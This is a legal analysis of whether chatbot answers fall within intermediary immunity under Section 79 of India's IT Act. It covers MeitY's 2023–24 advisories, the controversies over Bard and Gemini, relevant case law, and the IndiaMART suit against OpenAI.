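# India's Position That Generative AI Outputs Fall Outside Intermediary Immunity Under Section 79 of the IT Act

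## How Section 79 protects intermediaries

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) protects internet providers, web hosts, social networks and similar businesses from liability for material that other people put on their services. In 2023 and 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and its minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, warned AI companies that this protection would not cover unlawful answers from their chatbots. The dispute is about who is legally liable when unlawful material comes from a chatbot rather than a user.

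Lawyers call this kind of conditional immunity a safe harbour. Parliament enacted the present version through an amending Act of 2008, published in The Gazette of India. Its drafters did not have chatbots in mind, and the drafters of the original Act had not even thought of social media. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, by Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, notes that the Act does not specifically mention social media platforms but covers them because what they do with users' posts mostly fits the general definition of an intermediary. Whether a chatbot company also fits that definition depends on the Act's wording.

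### Who counts as an intermediary

Section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act, reproduced on the Income Tax Department's *Definitions* page, defines an intermediary as anyone who acts "on behalf of another person" in receiving, storing or transmitting an electronic record, or in providing "any service with respect to that record". The clause lists telecom, network and internet service providers, web hosts, search engines, online payment sites, auction sites, marketplaces and cyber cafes as examples. An "electronic record" includes data, images and sound that someone stores, receives or sends in electronic form, so an email, a post and a chatbot's answer all count.

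The Act defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for some records and not for others. A social network that stores a user's holiday photograph does so on the user's behalf and is an intermediary for that photograph, but not for its own press release about quarterly results. Similarly, the Act expressly lists online marketplaces as intermediaries, but Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, a lawyer's commentary on MeitY's advisories, notes that e-commerce companies selling their own inventory do not qualify.

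Clause (za) defines the counterpart, the originator, as a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message to someone else, or causes this to happen. The two definitions overlap, since both cover storing and transmitting, but an intermediary acts on behalf of another person, and the definition of originator excludes intermediaries. The verb "generates" appears only in the definition of originator, which is why that clause comes up so often in arguments about generative AI. The clause does not settle those arguments, because an intermediary may also provide "any service" with respect to a record, and because the word "originator" does not occur in Section 79. Protection under Section 79 therefore depends on whether a company is an intermediary for the record in question, and the company does not lose it simply by being an originator.

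### The immunity and its conditions

Section 79(1) frees an intermediary from liability for other people's information, data and links that it hosts or makes available, according to the full text in the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's legislation database, *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*. The sub-section overrides any other law in force, so an intermediary can plead it against a criminal charge as well as a civil claim. However, the 2008 amending Act also added a proviso to Section 81, under which nothing in the IT Act restricts a person from exercising rights under the Copyright Act or the Patents Act. This leaves room for argument about how far Section 79 applies to copyright and patents.

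The Explanation at the end of Section 79 defines "third party information" as "any information dealt with by an intermediary in his capacity as an intermediary". The test is therefore the capacity in which the company handled the information, and not directly who wrote it. That makes the definition close to circular, because it depends on the definition of an intermediary in Section 2(1)(w). In practice, a company that is not an intermediary for a given record cannot claim immunity under sub-section (1), however carefully it behaves.

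Sub-section (2) sets the conditions, in three limbs:

- (a) the intermediary does no more than give access to a communication system that carries third parties' information or holds it for a time; or
- (b) the intermediary does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, and choose or alter the information it carries;
- (c) the intermediary observes due diligence in discharging its duties under the Act, and observes any other guidelines that the central government prescribes.

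The Gazette text has "or" after limb (a) and only a semicolon between (b) and (c). This poor drafting permits two readings. Under the first, every intermediary must satisfy (c) and either (a) or (b). Under the second, satisfying (a) is enough, and (c) applies only to intermediaries relying on (b). Kakkar and colleagues adopt the first reading, and MeitY clearly assumes it too. It is also more sensible, since limb (c) refers to an intermediary's duties under the Act in general terms and doesn't exempt companies that merely provide access. The difference matters mostly to telecom carriers and other pure conduits. Limb (b) joins its three items with "and", which is usually understood to mean that the intermediary must refrain from all three.

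Sub-section (3) removes the immunity in either of two situations. Under (a), the intermediary has conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act. Under (b), the intermediary fails to expeditiously remove or disable access to material on its systems after receiving "actual knowledge", or a notification from the appropriate government or its agency, that someone is using the material to commit an unlawful act. The intermediary must remove the material or disable access without spoiling the evidence. Depending on the subject, the "appropriate government" can be a state government or the central one.

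### Actual knowledge after Shreya Singhal

The ordinary meaning of "actual knowledge" would include knowledge gained from an email complaint about an unlawful post. A platform that wanted to keep its immunity would then have to delete whatever anyone complained about, or risk misjudging whether each post was lawful.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), holding that actual knowledge under Section 79 means knowledge of a court order. According to Stanford's World Intermediary Liability Map (*Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*), an intermediary loses its protection only if it fails to comply with an order to remove the content, and a private party's request is not enough. Kakkar and colleagues add that the ruling has kept the government from creating an ordinary notice-and-takedown system, in which a user's complaint alone puts the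 immunity at risk.

The judgment left in place the other half of Section 79(3)(b), notification by the government, and litigants still disagree about what it permits. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, X Corp, which owns the social network X, has argued that *Shreya Singhal* allows takedowns only by court order or through Section 69A, the Act's separate procedure for blocking content.

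### What the IT Rules add

Limb (c) of sub-section (2) is short, and the government has supplemented it with a long set of rules, the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (IT Rules). These are delegated legislation, which the ministry makes under powers Parliament gave it in the Act, and they cannot override the Act. They apply to intermediaries generally, with extra duties for social media intermediaries with more than five million registered users in India.

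Rule 3(1) contains the core duties, and Indian Kanoon's *Section 3(1) in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* reproduces them. An intermediary must publish its terms of use and privacy policy, remind users of the consequences of breaking them, act on court orders and government notices, and preserve removed material for 180 days. The clause that matters most for AI is Rule 3(1)(b). It obliges the intermediary to tell users its terms and to "make reasonable efforts by itself, and to cause the users" not to host, display, publish, transmit or share eleven kinds of information. The list covers, among other things:

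- information that belongs to someone else, or infringes intellectual property;
- obscene material, invasions of privacy, and material harmful to children;
- deception about a message's origin, deliberate misinformation, and impersonation;
- threats to India's unity, security or public order;
- malicious code;
- anything that "violates any law for the time being in force".

In June 2022 MeitY proposed wording under which a platform "shall cause the user" not to post unlawful material. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan's earlier draft of the chapter on safe harbour, explains why this could not be taken literally. If a platform breached the Rules whenever a user posted something unlawful, it would lose its immunity just when it needed it, and Section 79(1) would protect no one. A ministry cannot repeal an Act of Parliament by making rules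 under it. The wording now in force requires only reasonable efforts, which makes the literal reading even harder to support.

The ministry has nonetheless described the duty in stronger terms. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, Chandrasekhar said that Rule 3(1)(b) "prohibits eleven types of content on the Indian Internet" and that platforms must ensure their users do not share it. The answer also refers to "zero tolerance" and "100% compliance". The text of the rule does not support this reading, because it requires reasonable efforts rather than success. However, the words "by itself" help the ministry, because they extend the duty beyond policing users to the intermediary's own conduct. This may be a problem for a company whose own software produces the offending material.

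Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules cannot rely on Section 79(1) and becomes "liable for punishment under any law for the time being in force", including the Indian Penal Code, which the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita has since replaced (Indian Kanoon, *Section 7 in Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)*). Section 79(3)(b) concerns a specific piece of material that the intermediary failed to remove, whereas Rule 7 refers to the intermediary itself. Rule 7 does not distinguish a late reminder to users from a refusal to obey a court, and it sets no limit on how long the loss of immunity lasts.

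### One defamatory post, step by step

Suppose a social network user posts a false claim that a named doctor sells counterfeit medicine. The doctor wants the post removed and wants damages from both the user and the network.

When a user posts on a social network, the post is an electronic record that the network stores and transmits on the user's behalf. This makes the user the post's originator and the network an intermediary for it. Because the network handles the post as an intermediary, the post is third-party information, and the network can claim immunity under Section 79(1).

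The network does more than provide access to a communication system, so it would probably rely on limb (b). The user started the transmission, the user's followers and settings determined who received it, and the network did not change the words. Feeds that rank and recommend posts complicate this, and courts have dealt with the point in cases on "active" and "passive" platforms. For limb (c), the network must show that it published its terms, told users what they may not post and made reasonable efforts to make them comply. Rule 3(1)(b) no longer names defamation, although the version that Kakkar and colleagues described in their draft did. The doctor would have to show that the post falls under another category, most likely information that violates any law. Even then, one false post does not prove that the network failed to make reasonable efforts.

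If the doctor now complains to the network, the complaint does not amount to actual knowledge under *Shreya Singhal*, and the network can leave the post up without forfeiting immunity under sub-section (3)(b). It cannot ignore the complaint, because the Rules also require it to resolve users' grievances. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that since February 2026 the network has had seven days to do this instead of fifteen. If the network chooses to delete the post, it does not "select or modify" information in the sense that would take it outside limb (b). The Rules expressly protect such removals, and according to JSA the 2026 amendment confirms that the protection extends to removal by automated tools.

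Suppose instead that the doctor obtains a court order and serves it on the network. The network must take the post down within thirty-six hours under the older text of Rule 3(1)(d), or within three hours under the 2026 amendment. If it does, it keeps its immunity and the doctor has a claim only against the user. If it fails to act in time, it loses immunity for that post under sub-section (3)(b). It would also lose immunity, under sub-section (3)(a), if it had encouraged the user to smear the doctor.

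### Losing immunity is not the same as being liable

Without Section 79 protection, the network is in the same position as any other defendant, and the doctor must still establish its liability. According to Kakkar and colleagues, a court can penalise an intermediary only if it finds that the content was illegal, that the intermediary bears secondary liability for hosting it, and that the intermediary does not qualify for safe harbour. Section 79 and the IT Rules concern only the last of these. If the accusation against the doctor is true, the network may defeat the defamation claim even though it ignored the order. In a criminal case, the prosecution must also prove whatever state of mind the offence requires.

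Rule 7 does not change this, although its phrase "liable for punishment" can suggest otherwise. Any punishment has to come from another law, whose own elements must be met. India also has no regulator that fines platforms for breaching the Rules in general. Kakkar and colleagues describe the threat of losing safe harbour as the only tool for holding platforms to account, and say it works only through individual court actions over particular unlawful content. They report that, as of early 2024, no platform in India had been held liable in a final judgment for hosting a user's unlawful post. The threat is still serious because Indian law criminalises a great deal of speech, including defamation, which is also a civil wrong.

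### Two ways for an AI provider to end up without immunity

The claim could also come from a chatbot instead of a user. If someone asks the chatbot about the doctor and it replies that the doctor sells counterfeit medicine, Section 79 might not protect the company that runs it, for either of two reasons.

The **status argument** is that the company is not an intermediary for that reply, because its own system generated the words and it was not storing or transmitting them on behalf of another person. On this argument, Section 79(1) never applied to the reply, and complying with the IT Rules cannot change that. Kakkar and colleagues note that publishers are typically strictly liable for what they publish, so if a court treated the company as the reply's publisher, the claimant might not need to establish secondary liability for somebody else's words.

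The **due-diligence argument** is that the company is an intermediary but has broken the conditions for immunity. On this argument, it failed to make reasonable efforts under Rule 3(1)(b) to keep unlawful material off its service, so it does not satisfy Section 79(2)(c) and loses its immunity under Rule 7.

The status and due-diligence arguments would both leave the company unprotected, and public discussion often conflates them, but they contradict each other when applied to the same reply. The IT Rules impose due diligence on intermediaries, so if the ministry succeeds with the status argument, it can no longer use the Rules to control the company's output. Tripathy's commentary shows how unsettled the classification was in March 2024. It treats OpenAI's ChatGPT as an intermediary to which MeitY's advisory applies directly, but places other AI developers outside the Rules, subject only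 to the terms their intermediary customers write into contracts. The two arguments would also require different evidence in court: how and for whom the reply was produced under the status argument, and what the company had done to prevent it under the due-diligence argument.

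## What the minister and the advisories said, and how industry responded

Chandrasekhar stated the Indian government's position on chatbots in posts on X and in remarks to reporters, and MeitY followed with letters to platforms. The wording changed several times between November 2023 and March 2024.

### The Bard post

In November 2023 an X user shared a screenshot in which Google's chatbot Bard declined to summarise an article from OpIndia and called the website biased and unreliable. Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* describes OpIndia as supporting the government. The minister, Chandrasekhar, responded on 16 November in a post quoted in Mishra (2023), *Platforms with algo biases not protected under IT rule*. He called search bias, algorithmic bias and biased AI models "real violations" of the obligations that Rule 3(1)(b) places on platforms. He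 added that people with a grievance could file FIRs (first information reports, which open a police investigation) and that "safe harbour/immunity under section 79 will not apply to these cases".

The argument's first step, that bias breaches Rule 3(1)(b), is weak. None of the rule's eleven categories mentions bias, as Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out to Scroll. The closest is probably misinformation, but that category covers only what someone communicates knowingly and intentionally, a test that is hard to apply to a chatbot. The rule also deals with material that people host, publish or share, and it is hard to see how Bard's refusal to summarise an article falls under it, unless the complaint is about the unflattering description of OpIndia.

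In an interview the same day, Chandrasekhar went further, saying that safe harbour would not cover any biased content from Bard, ChatGPT and similar systems (Grover and Raj, 2023, *No safe harbour for platforms on AI bias*). He said a disclaimer that the content was experimental would not help, because intermediaries had "no business to put out any experimental content to the public". Bard and ChatGPT both carried such disclaimers. On 25 December, *NO SAFE HARBOUR FOR FIRMS* (Grover, 2023) reported a similar warning from unnamed sources that companies releasing experimental versions with only a disclaimer would lose safe harbour if users came to harm.

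The minister also told Grover and Raj that a planned Digital India Bill would deal with AI in detail, but that there was no legal vacuum in the meantime. The ministry had been less sure of this in March. MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), slides from a public consultation that month, lists the growing variety of online services, including AI, among challenges "beyond the scope of IT Act".

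### The deepfake advisory of December 2023

MeitY's first advisories on AI were about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that a November 2023 advisory required large social networks to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected to keep safe harbour. A second advisory, on 26 December, asked all intermediaries to tell users clearly and precisely what content the law prohibits, particularly under Rule 3(1)(b), according to the media-law site IPRMENTLAW (2024).

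The December advisory added little to the existing Rules, and MeitY did not claim otherwise. According to Chambers and Partners' *Investing in AI in India*, the ministry told members of Parliament who asked about deepfakes that the IT Act was already adequate. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, on 2 February 2024, it described the advisory as a direction to comply with due diligence and grievance procedures, and treated failure to do so as a breach of the IT Rules. The advisory dealt with what users post, not with chatbots' own answers, which became the issue two months later.

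### The Gemini episode

On 23 February 2024 an X user posted screenshots of Gemini, the successor to Bard, answering whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. In the answer, which Storyboard18 quotes in full, Gemini said Modi had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". It said the accusations were based on the Hindu nationalism of his Bharatiya Janata Party, its suppression of dissent and its violence towards religious minorities.

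The user had also asked Gemini similar questions about Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Donald Trump. Gemini answered that the matter was complex and highly contested in Zelenskyy's case, according to Scroll's *Only 'large platforms' need Centre's permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024). It gave no view on Trump and suggested a Google search, according to afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses*. A journalist associated with the news site Firstpost called the chatbot "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note.

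Chandrasekhar replied that these were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) and of "several provisions of the Criminal code". He did not name the provisions in the post, or say which of the eleven categories the answer fell into. An unnamed official said the ministry would send Google a show-cause notice, requiring it to justify its conduct, and would prosecute if the reply was unsatisfactory.

The next day, a Google spokesperson said the company had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable", especially on current events and politics. Telangana Today's *'Digital Nagriks' not to be experimented with 'unreliable' AI models* (2024) reports this statement and the minister's reply that safety and trust were a legal obligation, that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", and that India's digital citizens were not to be experimented on. Lokmat Times' *Google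 Apologizes to Indian Govt for Gemini's Unreliable Results on PM Modi* (2024) reports that by 4 March Chandrasekhar had said that MeitY had sent its notice and that Google had apologised.

The minister's charge was legally weak, because Gemini's answer reported an accusation that critics of the government do make and gave grounds for it. The comparison with Trump helps the minister more than the answer does. Google evidently could steer Gemini away from a question about a politician, and had done so for an American one. If Rule 3(1)(b) requires reasonable efforts "by itself", a safeguard that a company has built for one country is a fair measure of what it could reasonably do in another. That argument would still apply only if Gemini's answer was unlawful.

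The minister's position on disclaimers was stronger, because no general rule of law lets a company avoid liability by announcing that its product may be faulty. ThePrint's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI* carries comments of 2 March in which Chandrasekhar asked platforms to disclose that a system was under trial and to obtain users' consent before deploying it, rather than apologise afterwards. A general election was approaching, and MeitY was already worried about fabricated political material. The minister denied that the government wanted control for itself, but said that letting just any platform onto the internet was not healthy.

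### The two March advisories side by side

A week after the Gemini exchange, MeitY put these demands in a letter dated 1 March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The letter opens with a complaint that intermediaries and platforms were failing in their due diligence, and it required them to report within fifteen days on what they had done. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* gives the deadline as 16 March, but MeitY replaced the letter with a new one on 15 March.

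| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | The same |
| Unlawful content | AI tools must not permit users to host or share content that is unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b), or to violate the IT Act | The same, extended to other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of the electoral process | The same |
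| Government permission | Explicit permission required for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Dropped |
| Labelling of models | Label warning that the output may be fallible or unreliable | Kept, and now the only condition for release |
| User consent | A "consent popup" may carry the warning | A popup or an equivalent mechanism |
| Notice to users | Terms of service must explain the consequences of dealing in unlawful information | The same |
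| Metadata | Permanent label or identifier on potential misinformation or deepfakes, traceable to the tool, the user or the first originator | Kept, and extended to whoever later alters the material |
| Status report | Within fifteen days | Dropped |
| Compliance date | Immediate | Immediate |
| Stated consequences | Possible prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law | The same |

Lawyers' summaries of the second letter differ on some details. Lexplosion repeats the old wording on unlawful content and metadata, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* reports that MeitY widened both. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) agrees with JSA about unlawful content and calls the result expansive. The change on unlawful content matters little in practice, because the last category in Rule 3(1)(b) already covers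 anything that violates any law in force.

The disagreement over permission is more important. MeitY's second advisory, which superseded the first on 15 March, removed the permission requirement for everyone, as AZB & Partners and Lexplosion report. Some commentary says the requirement survived for the largest platforms, but the advisory's wording does not support this. Inc42's *IT Ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* quotes the clause, under which such models "should be made available to users in India only after appropriately labelling" their possible fallibility. The clause sets no other condition and draws no distinction by size. The idea of a rule for large platforms comes only from ministers' remarks of 4 March about the first advisory, and AZB & Partners note that MeitY wrote none of those remarks into the second.

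In both letters, MeitY asked for more than the Rules do. Rule 3(1)(b) calls for reasonable efforts, but MeitY told platforms to "ensure" that their systems did not permit unlawful content or any bias. The clause on unlawful content also concerns what *users* do with AI tools. An answer like Gemini's comes from the company's own system in response to a question, so it fits more naturally under the clause on bias and elections, which has the least support in the Rules.

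The government relaxed its position on releasing experimental AI systems considerably in four months. In November the minister thought they should not be on the public internet. The 1 March advisory let companies release them with permission and a label, and the 15 March advisory dropped the permission requirement but kept the label. The government's position on liability did not change, and neither advisory offered immunity to a company that labelled its model properly.

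### Which legal argument the government was making

Nearly all of these statements rest on the due-diligence argument, under which an AI company is an intermediary that loses protection by breaking the Rules. The Bard post refers to obligations under Rule 3(1)(b), which bind only intermediaries, and the Gemini post alleges a breach of the same rule. In the November interview, Chandrasekhar called the companies behind chatbots "intermediaries". The 1 March advisory does not mention Section 79 or safe harbour, but its subject line is due diligence, and its metadata clause covers "any intermediary" whose software permits or facilitates the synthetic creation of text, audio or images. MeitY evidently applied the term to companies whose tools generate content as well as to those that host it.

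The ministry's earlier thinking supports the same conclusion. In its March 2023 slides, the ministry listed AI among the "different types of intermediaries", alongside search engines, gaming and e-commerce, and then asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all. Chandrasekhar's reason, according to The Hindu, was that the platforms of the 2000s had turned into many kinds of business that needed different guardrails. This is an argument for a new statute, and it presupposes that AI companies had a claim to immunity under the old one.

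Neither Chandrasekhar nor MeitY is known to have said on the record in 2023 or 2024 that a chatbot is not an intermediary. The minister came closest in March 2023, when he said of the planned law that whether to refer to types of intermediaries, "players on the Internet" or service providers was "a decision we have to take" (Barik, 2023, *A new law for the Internet*). This left the label open for future legislation and did not reclassify anyone under the IT Act. Neither the Act nor the Rules define "platform", so the advisories' phrase "intermediaries / platforms" could be read to cover companies that are not intermediaries. Tripathy doubts that MeitY meant this, and argues that regulating non-intermediaries through an advisory letter would be open to challenge as overreach.

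The government's position in these years was therefore narrower than the claim that AI output falls outside Section 79. By the minister's reasoning, Google would keep its immunity for Gemini's answers as long as it met its duties under the Rules. That broader claim came mostly from lawyers and campaigners, who used it against the minister. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Scroll that a chatbot's answer could not breach Rule 3(1)(b) because it was not third-party information.

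### Start-ups, lawyers and campaigners respond

The permission requirement caused most of the anger. Sinha quotes the complaint that it "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and favours giant corporations that can afford testing and government approval. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW.

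Chandrasekhar responded on 4 March with two posts. In the first, quoted in Free Press Journal's *AI Advisory Applicable To Big Platforms, Not On Start-Ups*, the minister said that the advisory was aimed at significant platforms, that only large ones needed permission, and that start-ups were exempt. He called seeking permission, labelling a model and obtaining users' consent an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". In the second, according to Sinha, he reminded companies that they could face criminal liability and lose safe harbour over unlawful content, and presented prior permission as a way to protect themselves.

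Insurance is an odd description, since a ministry's approval of a product gives the company no protection under Section 79 or the IT Rules. A court hearing a consumer's claim would have no obvious reason to treat MeitY's permission as a defence. Sinha asks which provision would allow the government to grant such protection and, if it was valuable, why smaller companies could not have it.

The exemption was also unclear, because neither the IT Act nor the Rules define "large platforms" or "start-ups", and AZB & Partners point out that a start-up can have a very large user base. Krutrim, a chatbot from the founder of the Indian ride-hailing company Ola, had opened to the public on 26 February. Grover (2024), in *Govt nod, user consent must for GenAI models*, named it with Gemini and ChatGPT among the services that would need permission, but a day later it was unclear whether Krutrim still did.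 On 4 March Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister above Chandrasekhar, limited the advisory to "significant social media intermediaries", a category that the Rules do define. That category covers services that primarily or solely let users interact with each other. A stand-alone chatbot arguably does not do this, so on Vaishnaw's reading the advisory might not have covered the kind of product that provoked it.

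Lawyers also doubted that MeitY had the power to demand permission. Sinha writes that an advisory has no statutory force and can only explain existing law. Tripathy considers the demand arguably an overreach, since the IT Act gives the government no power to license AI models, and adds that a minister's posts on X have no statutory effect either. AZB & Partners regard even the milder second advisory as a non-binding recommendation, and cite Vaishnaw's confirmation of this. But much of the second advisory restates Rule 3, as Tripathy notes, so a company that disregards it may breach the Rules themselves. Chandrasekhar told Grover that the first advisory signalled what future regulation would look like, which gave companies another reason to comply.

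Other objections concerned what compliance would involve. Pranesh Prakash, a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, told Scroll that people disagree about what counts as bias, and that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Tripathy's example is that many Indian languages assign a gender to nouns, so a check for gender bias that works in English will not work in them. IPRMENTLAW observes that no company can guarantee its model's accuracy, so a rule for "unreliable" models would cover all of them. JSA complains that the "consent popup" would only inform users, though such popups are meant to obtain consent.

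Several of the people Scroll interviewed feared a chilling effect. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology-policy site Medianama, warned that holding a chatbot's creator liable for an answer to a single user would harm the development of publicly available AI in India. Pahwa also thought the law should treat the chatbot differently from the person who publishes a screenshot, because the original conversation is private. Narendran expected a "huge deterrent impact", and Waghre said all intermediaries would now operate under ambiguity. They made these predictions within days of the first advisory, before MeitY withdrew the permission requirement.

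*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024), a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, praises the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. Sinha, writing before the revision, had compared the first advisory to a 2015 draft encryption policy that the government withdrew within a month. Both descriptions fit a ministry that responded to objections after publishing. The revision removed the demand that start-ups had protested against most, but it kept the instruction to prevent any bias, which Tripathy considers difficult to comply with fully.

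## Whether a chatbot is an intermediary for what it generates

Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaching an intermediary's duties, but did not explain why Google was an intermediary for Gemini's answer about Modi. If Google was not an intermediary for that answer, it had no immunity to lose and no duty under the IT Rules to breach. To claim the immunity, Google would have to qualify as an intermediary for that answer and meet the conditions in Section 79(2).

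### Whose information is the answer?

The exchange produced at least two electronic records, the question and the answer. The user wrote the question, and Google received and stored it on the user's behalf, so Google is probably an intermediary for the question. The answer needs its own analysis.

The Act defines "third party information" as information that an intermediary handles in its capacity as an intermediary. Google's claim therefore depends on whether it handled Gemini's answer on behalf of another person, who could be the user or someone whose writing Google used to train Gemini.

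The training material is a poor basis for immunity. Gemini attributed the accusation to "some experts", and critics of Modi have certainly published it, but no expert sent Google a record to pass on, and Gemini did not forward any critic's article. Training adjusts a language model to predict text, and the model then composes a reply from the patterns it has absorbed. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, read the definition of an intermediary as covering functions that a company performs on existing records, which is a poor fit for chatbots. The Act's wording mostly supports them, since nobody can receive, store or transmit a record before it exists. The phrase "any service with respect to that record" is looser and could perhaps cover creating a record at someone's request.

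The user is a better candidate, having chosen the subject, introduced the word "fascist" and asked for the answer. On this view Gemini is a tool, and its output belongs to whoever operates it, much as a letter belongs to the person who typed it and not to the maker of the word processor. This is persuasive when someone asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a pasted article, but much less so for the Modi question, because the grounds Gemini gave, such as the party's Hindu nationalism, came from the model. The user also wanted to find out what Gemini would reply, so saying that Google wrote the answer on the user's behalf would make the user both its author and its only reader.

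Pahwa told Scroll that the user, the developer and the algorithm all contribute to a chatbot's output, because it depends on the prompt, the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and chance. This describes the technology accurately. But even if the user contributed something, Google did not act on anyone else's behalf for the part that its own system supplied.

### Who starts the transmission, and who chooses the words?

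Even if a court accepted that Google was an intermediary for Gemini's answer, Google could not rely on Section 79(2)(a), because Gemini does more than give access to a system that carries other people's information. Google would need Section 79(2)(b), which requires that the intermediary not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information in it.

Google has a good case that it neither initiated the transmission nor selected the receiver, because Gemini was responding to the user's question and sent the answer to that user. It is harder for Google to argue that it did not select the information, because the model generated every word of the answer. Google's best reply is that the process was automatic and no employee saw the text, and it would rely on the Delhi High Court's decision in *Myspace v. Super Cassettes Industries Ltd* (2016) to support this.

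Super Cassettes, a music company, sued the social network MySpace because users were uploading its songs. It argued that MySpace modified the content by changing the format of uploaded files and inserting advertisements. The Delhi High Court disagreed because MySpace altered the format and not the content, and even that happened automatically, without MySpace's control or knowledge. The court also held that MySpace did not choose its audience, and that providing a "share" button does not initiate a transmission, since users decide whether to press it. Finally, it held that the proviso to Section 81 does not stop an intermediary from pleading safe harbour in a copyright case.

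The ruling was lenient, but it does not establish that automation alone excuses a change of content, because the court relied on both reasons together. Google can invoke only the one about automation. MySpace's software processed files that other people had finished, whereas Gemini's software wrote the answer. The judges also stressed that MySpace provided a platform "without adding or contributing any information on its own", and distinguished user-generated content from material that an intermediary posts itself. These views were prima facie, meaning formed before trial, and the court left the extent of automation and human control to be decided on evidence.

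The judgment's reasoning about knowledge is more useful to an AI company. The court said it could not attribute knowledge of infringement to MySpace if the process was entirely automatic, but could if the software needed a person's approval. An AI company could argue similarly when accused of an offence that requires knowledge or intent, as a defence to liability separate from Section 79.

Two years later the same court took a stricter approach in *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj*. The shoe designer sued Darveys.com, a site selling luxury brands, over counterfeit shoes. According to Mondaq, Darveys argued that it merely linked sellers and consumers, but the site's design weakened that argument by giving the impression of an affiliation with Louboutin. The judge held that websites that actively participate in sales are not intermediaries. Stanford's WILMap describes the ruling as raising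 the threshold for safe harbour.

Ten days later, the same judge repeated the reasoning in *Skullcandy Inc vs Shri Shyam Telecom & Ors* (Singh, 2018), quoting extracts from *Louboutin*. The extracts list 26 tasks that a marketplace might perform, including creating a product's listing, guaranteeing authenticity, advertising, packaging and collecting payment. A site that performs many of them may "cross the line from being an intermediary to an active participant". In the extracts, the judge also interprets limb (b) strictly, as protecting a platform that does not have "the power to select or modify the information".

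A chatbot company has that power over its output and uses it, so *Louboutin* appears to defeat Google's claim. However, nearly all the tasks on the list concern selling goods, and the judgment reads limb (b) too broadly, because any social network that can edit or delete a post has the power to modify information. *Myspace* carries more weight as a precedent because two judges decided it on appeal, while a single judge decided *Louboutin*. In *Amazon v. Amway* (2020), another two-judge bench in Delhi held that Section 79 does not distinguish active from passive intermediaries. The words of the Act provide a better argument against immunity. Because Gemini composed the answer, it is hard to argue that Google handled it for someone else, and even harder to argue that Google did not select it.

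### Narendran's objection and Pahwa's

If that is right, it weakens the minister's charge against Google and supports Narendran's objection that Rule 3(1)(b) cannot apply to an answer that is not third-party information. Narendran told Scroll that a chatbot learns from millions of people's opinions about the prime minister and forms a response from them, rather than passing any of them on.

The rule does not contain the words "third-party information", and the minister could point to the phrase "by itself". But Rule 3(1) binds only intermediaries, so if Google was not an intermediary for the answer, it is difficult to see how the Rules governed the answer. Google's status as an intermediary for the user's question, or for videos on YouTube, would not extend the Rules to the answer.

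Narendran's objection therefore defeats the alleged breach, but a company that relies on it gives up safe harbour for the same answer and must defend itself under ordinary law. Narendran did not welcome that outcome and argued that AI should have legal protection, subject to safeguards such as filters. The government would still have to identify an offence, which Chandrasekhar had not done.

Pahwa's point that a chat is private until someone publishes a screenshot concerns liability more than intermediary status. Privacy can greatly limit harm, since Gemini's answer would have reached only one reader if the user had not shared it, but it is not a complete defence. In defamation law, telling one person other than the person defamed counts as publication, so a false answer about a doctor could qualify even if it never left the chat window. Rule 3(1)(b) also covers displaying and transmitting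 information, neither of which requires a public audience.

### IndiaMART v. OpenAI

The Calcutta High Court considered the status of a chatbot in a dispute between IndiaMART and OpenAI. IndiaMART has run an online marketplace for business buyers and suppliers since 1996, with free and paid listings. It complained that ChatGPT's answers omitted its website and listings but gave working links to other sites, and that IndiaMART was losing business as a result.

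In December 2025 the Calcutta High Court found that IndiaMART had a strong prima facie case against OpenAI and accepted that continued exclusion could cause commercial injury, as reported in Bar and Bench's *"Strong case": Calcutta High Court in IndiaMART suit against OpenAI*. But no lawyer had appeared for OpenAI, according to LawStreet Journal. The court declined to grant interim relief without hearing OpenAI and listed the matter for 13 January 2026.

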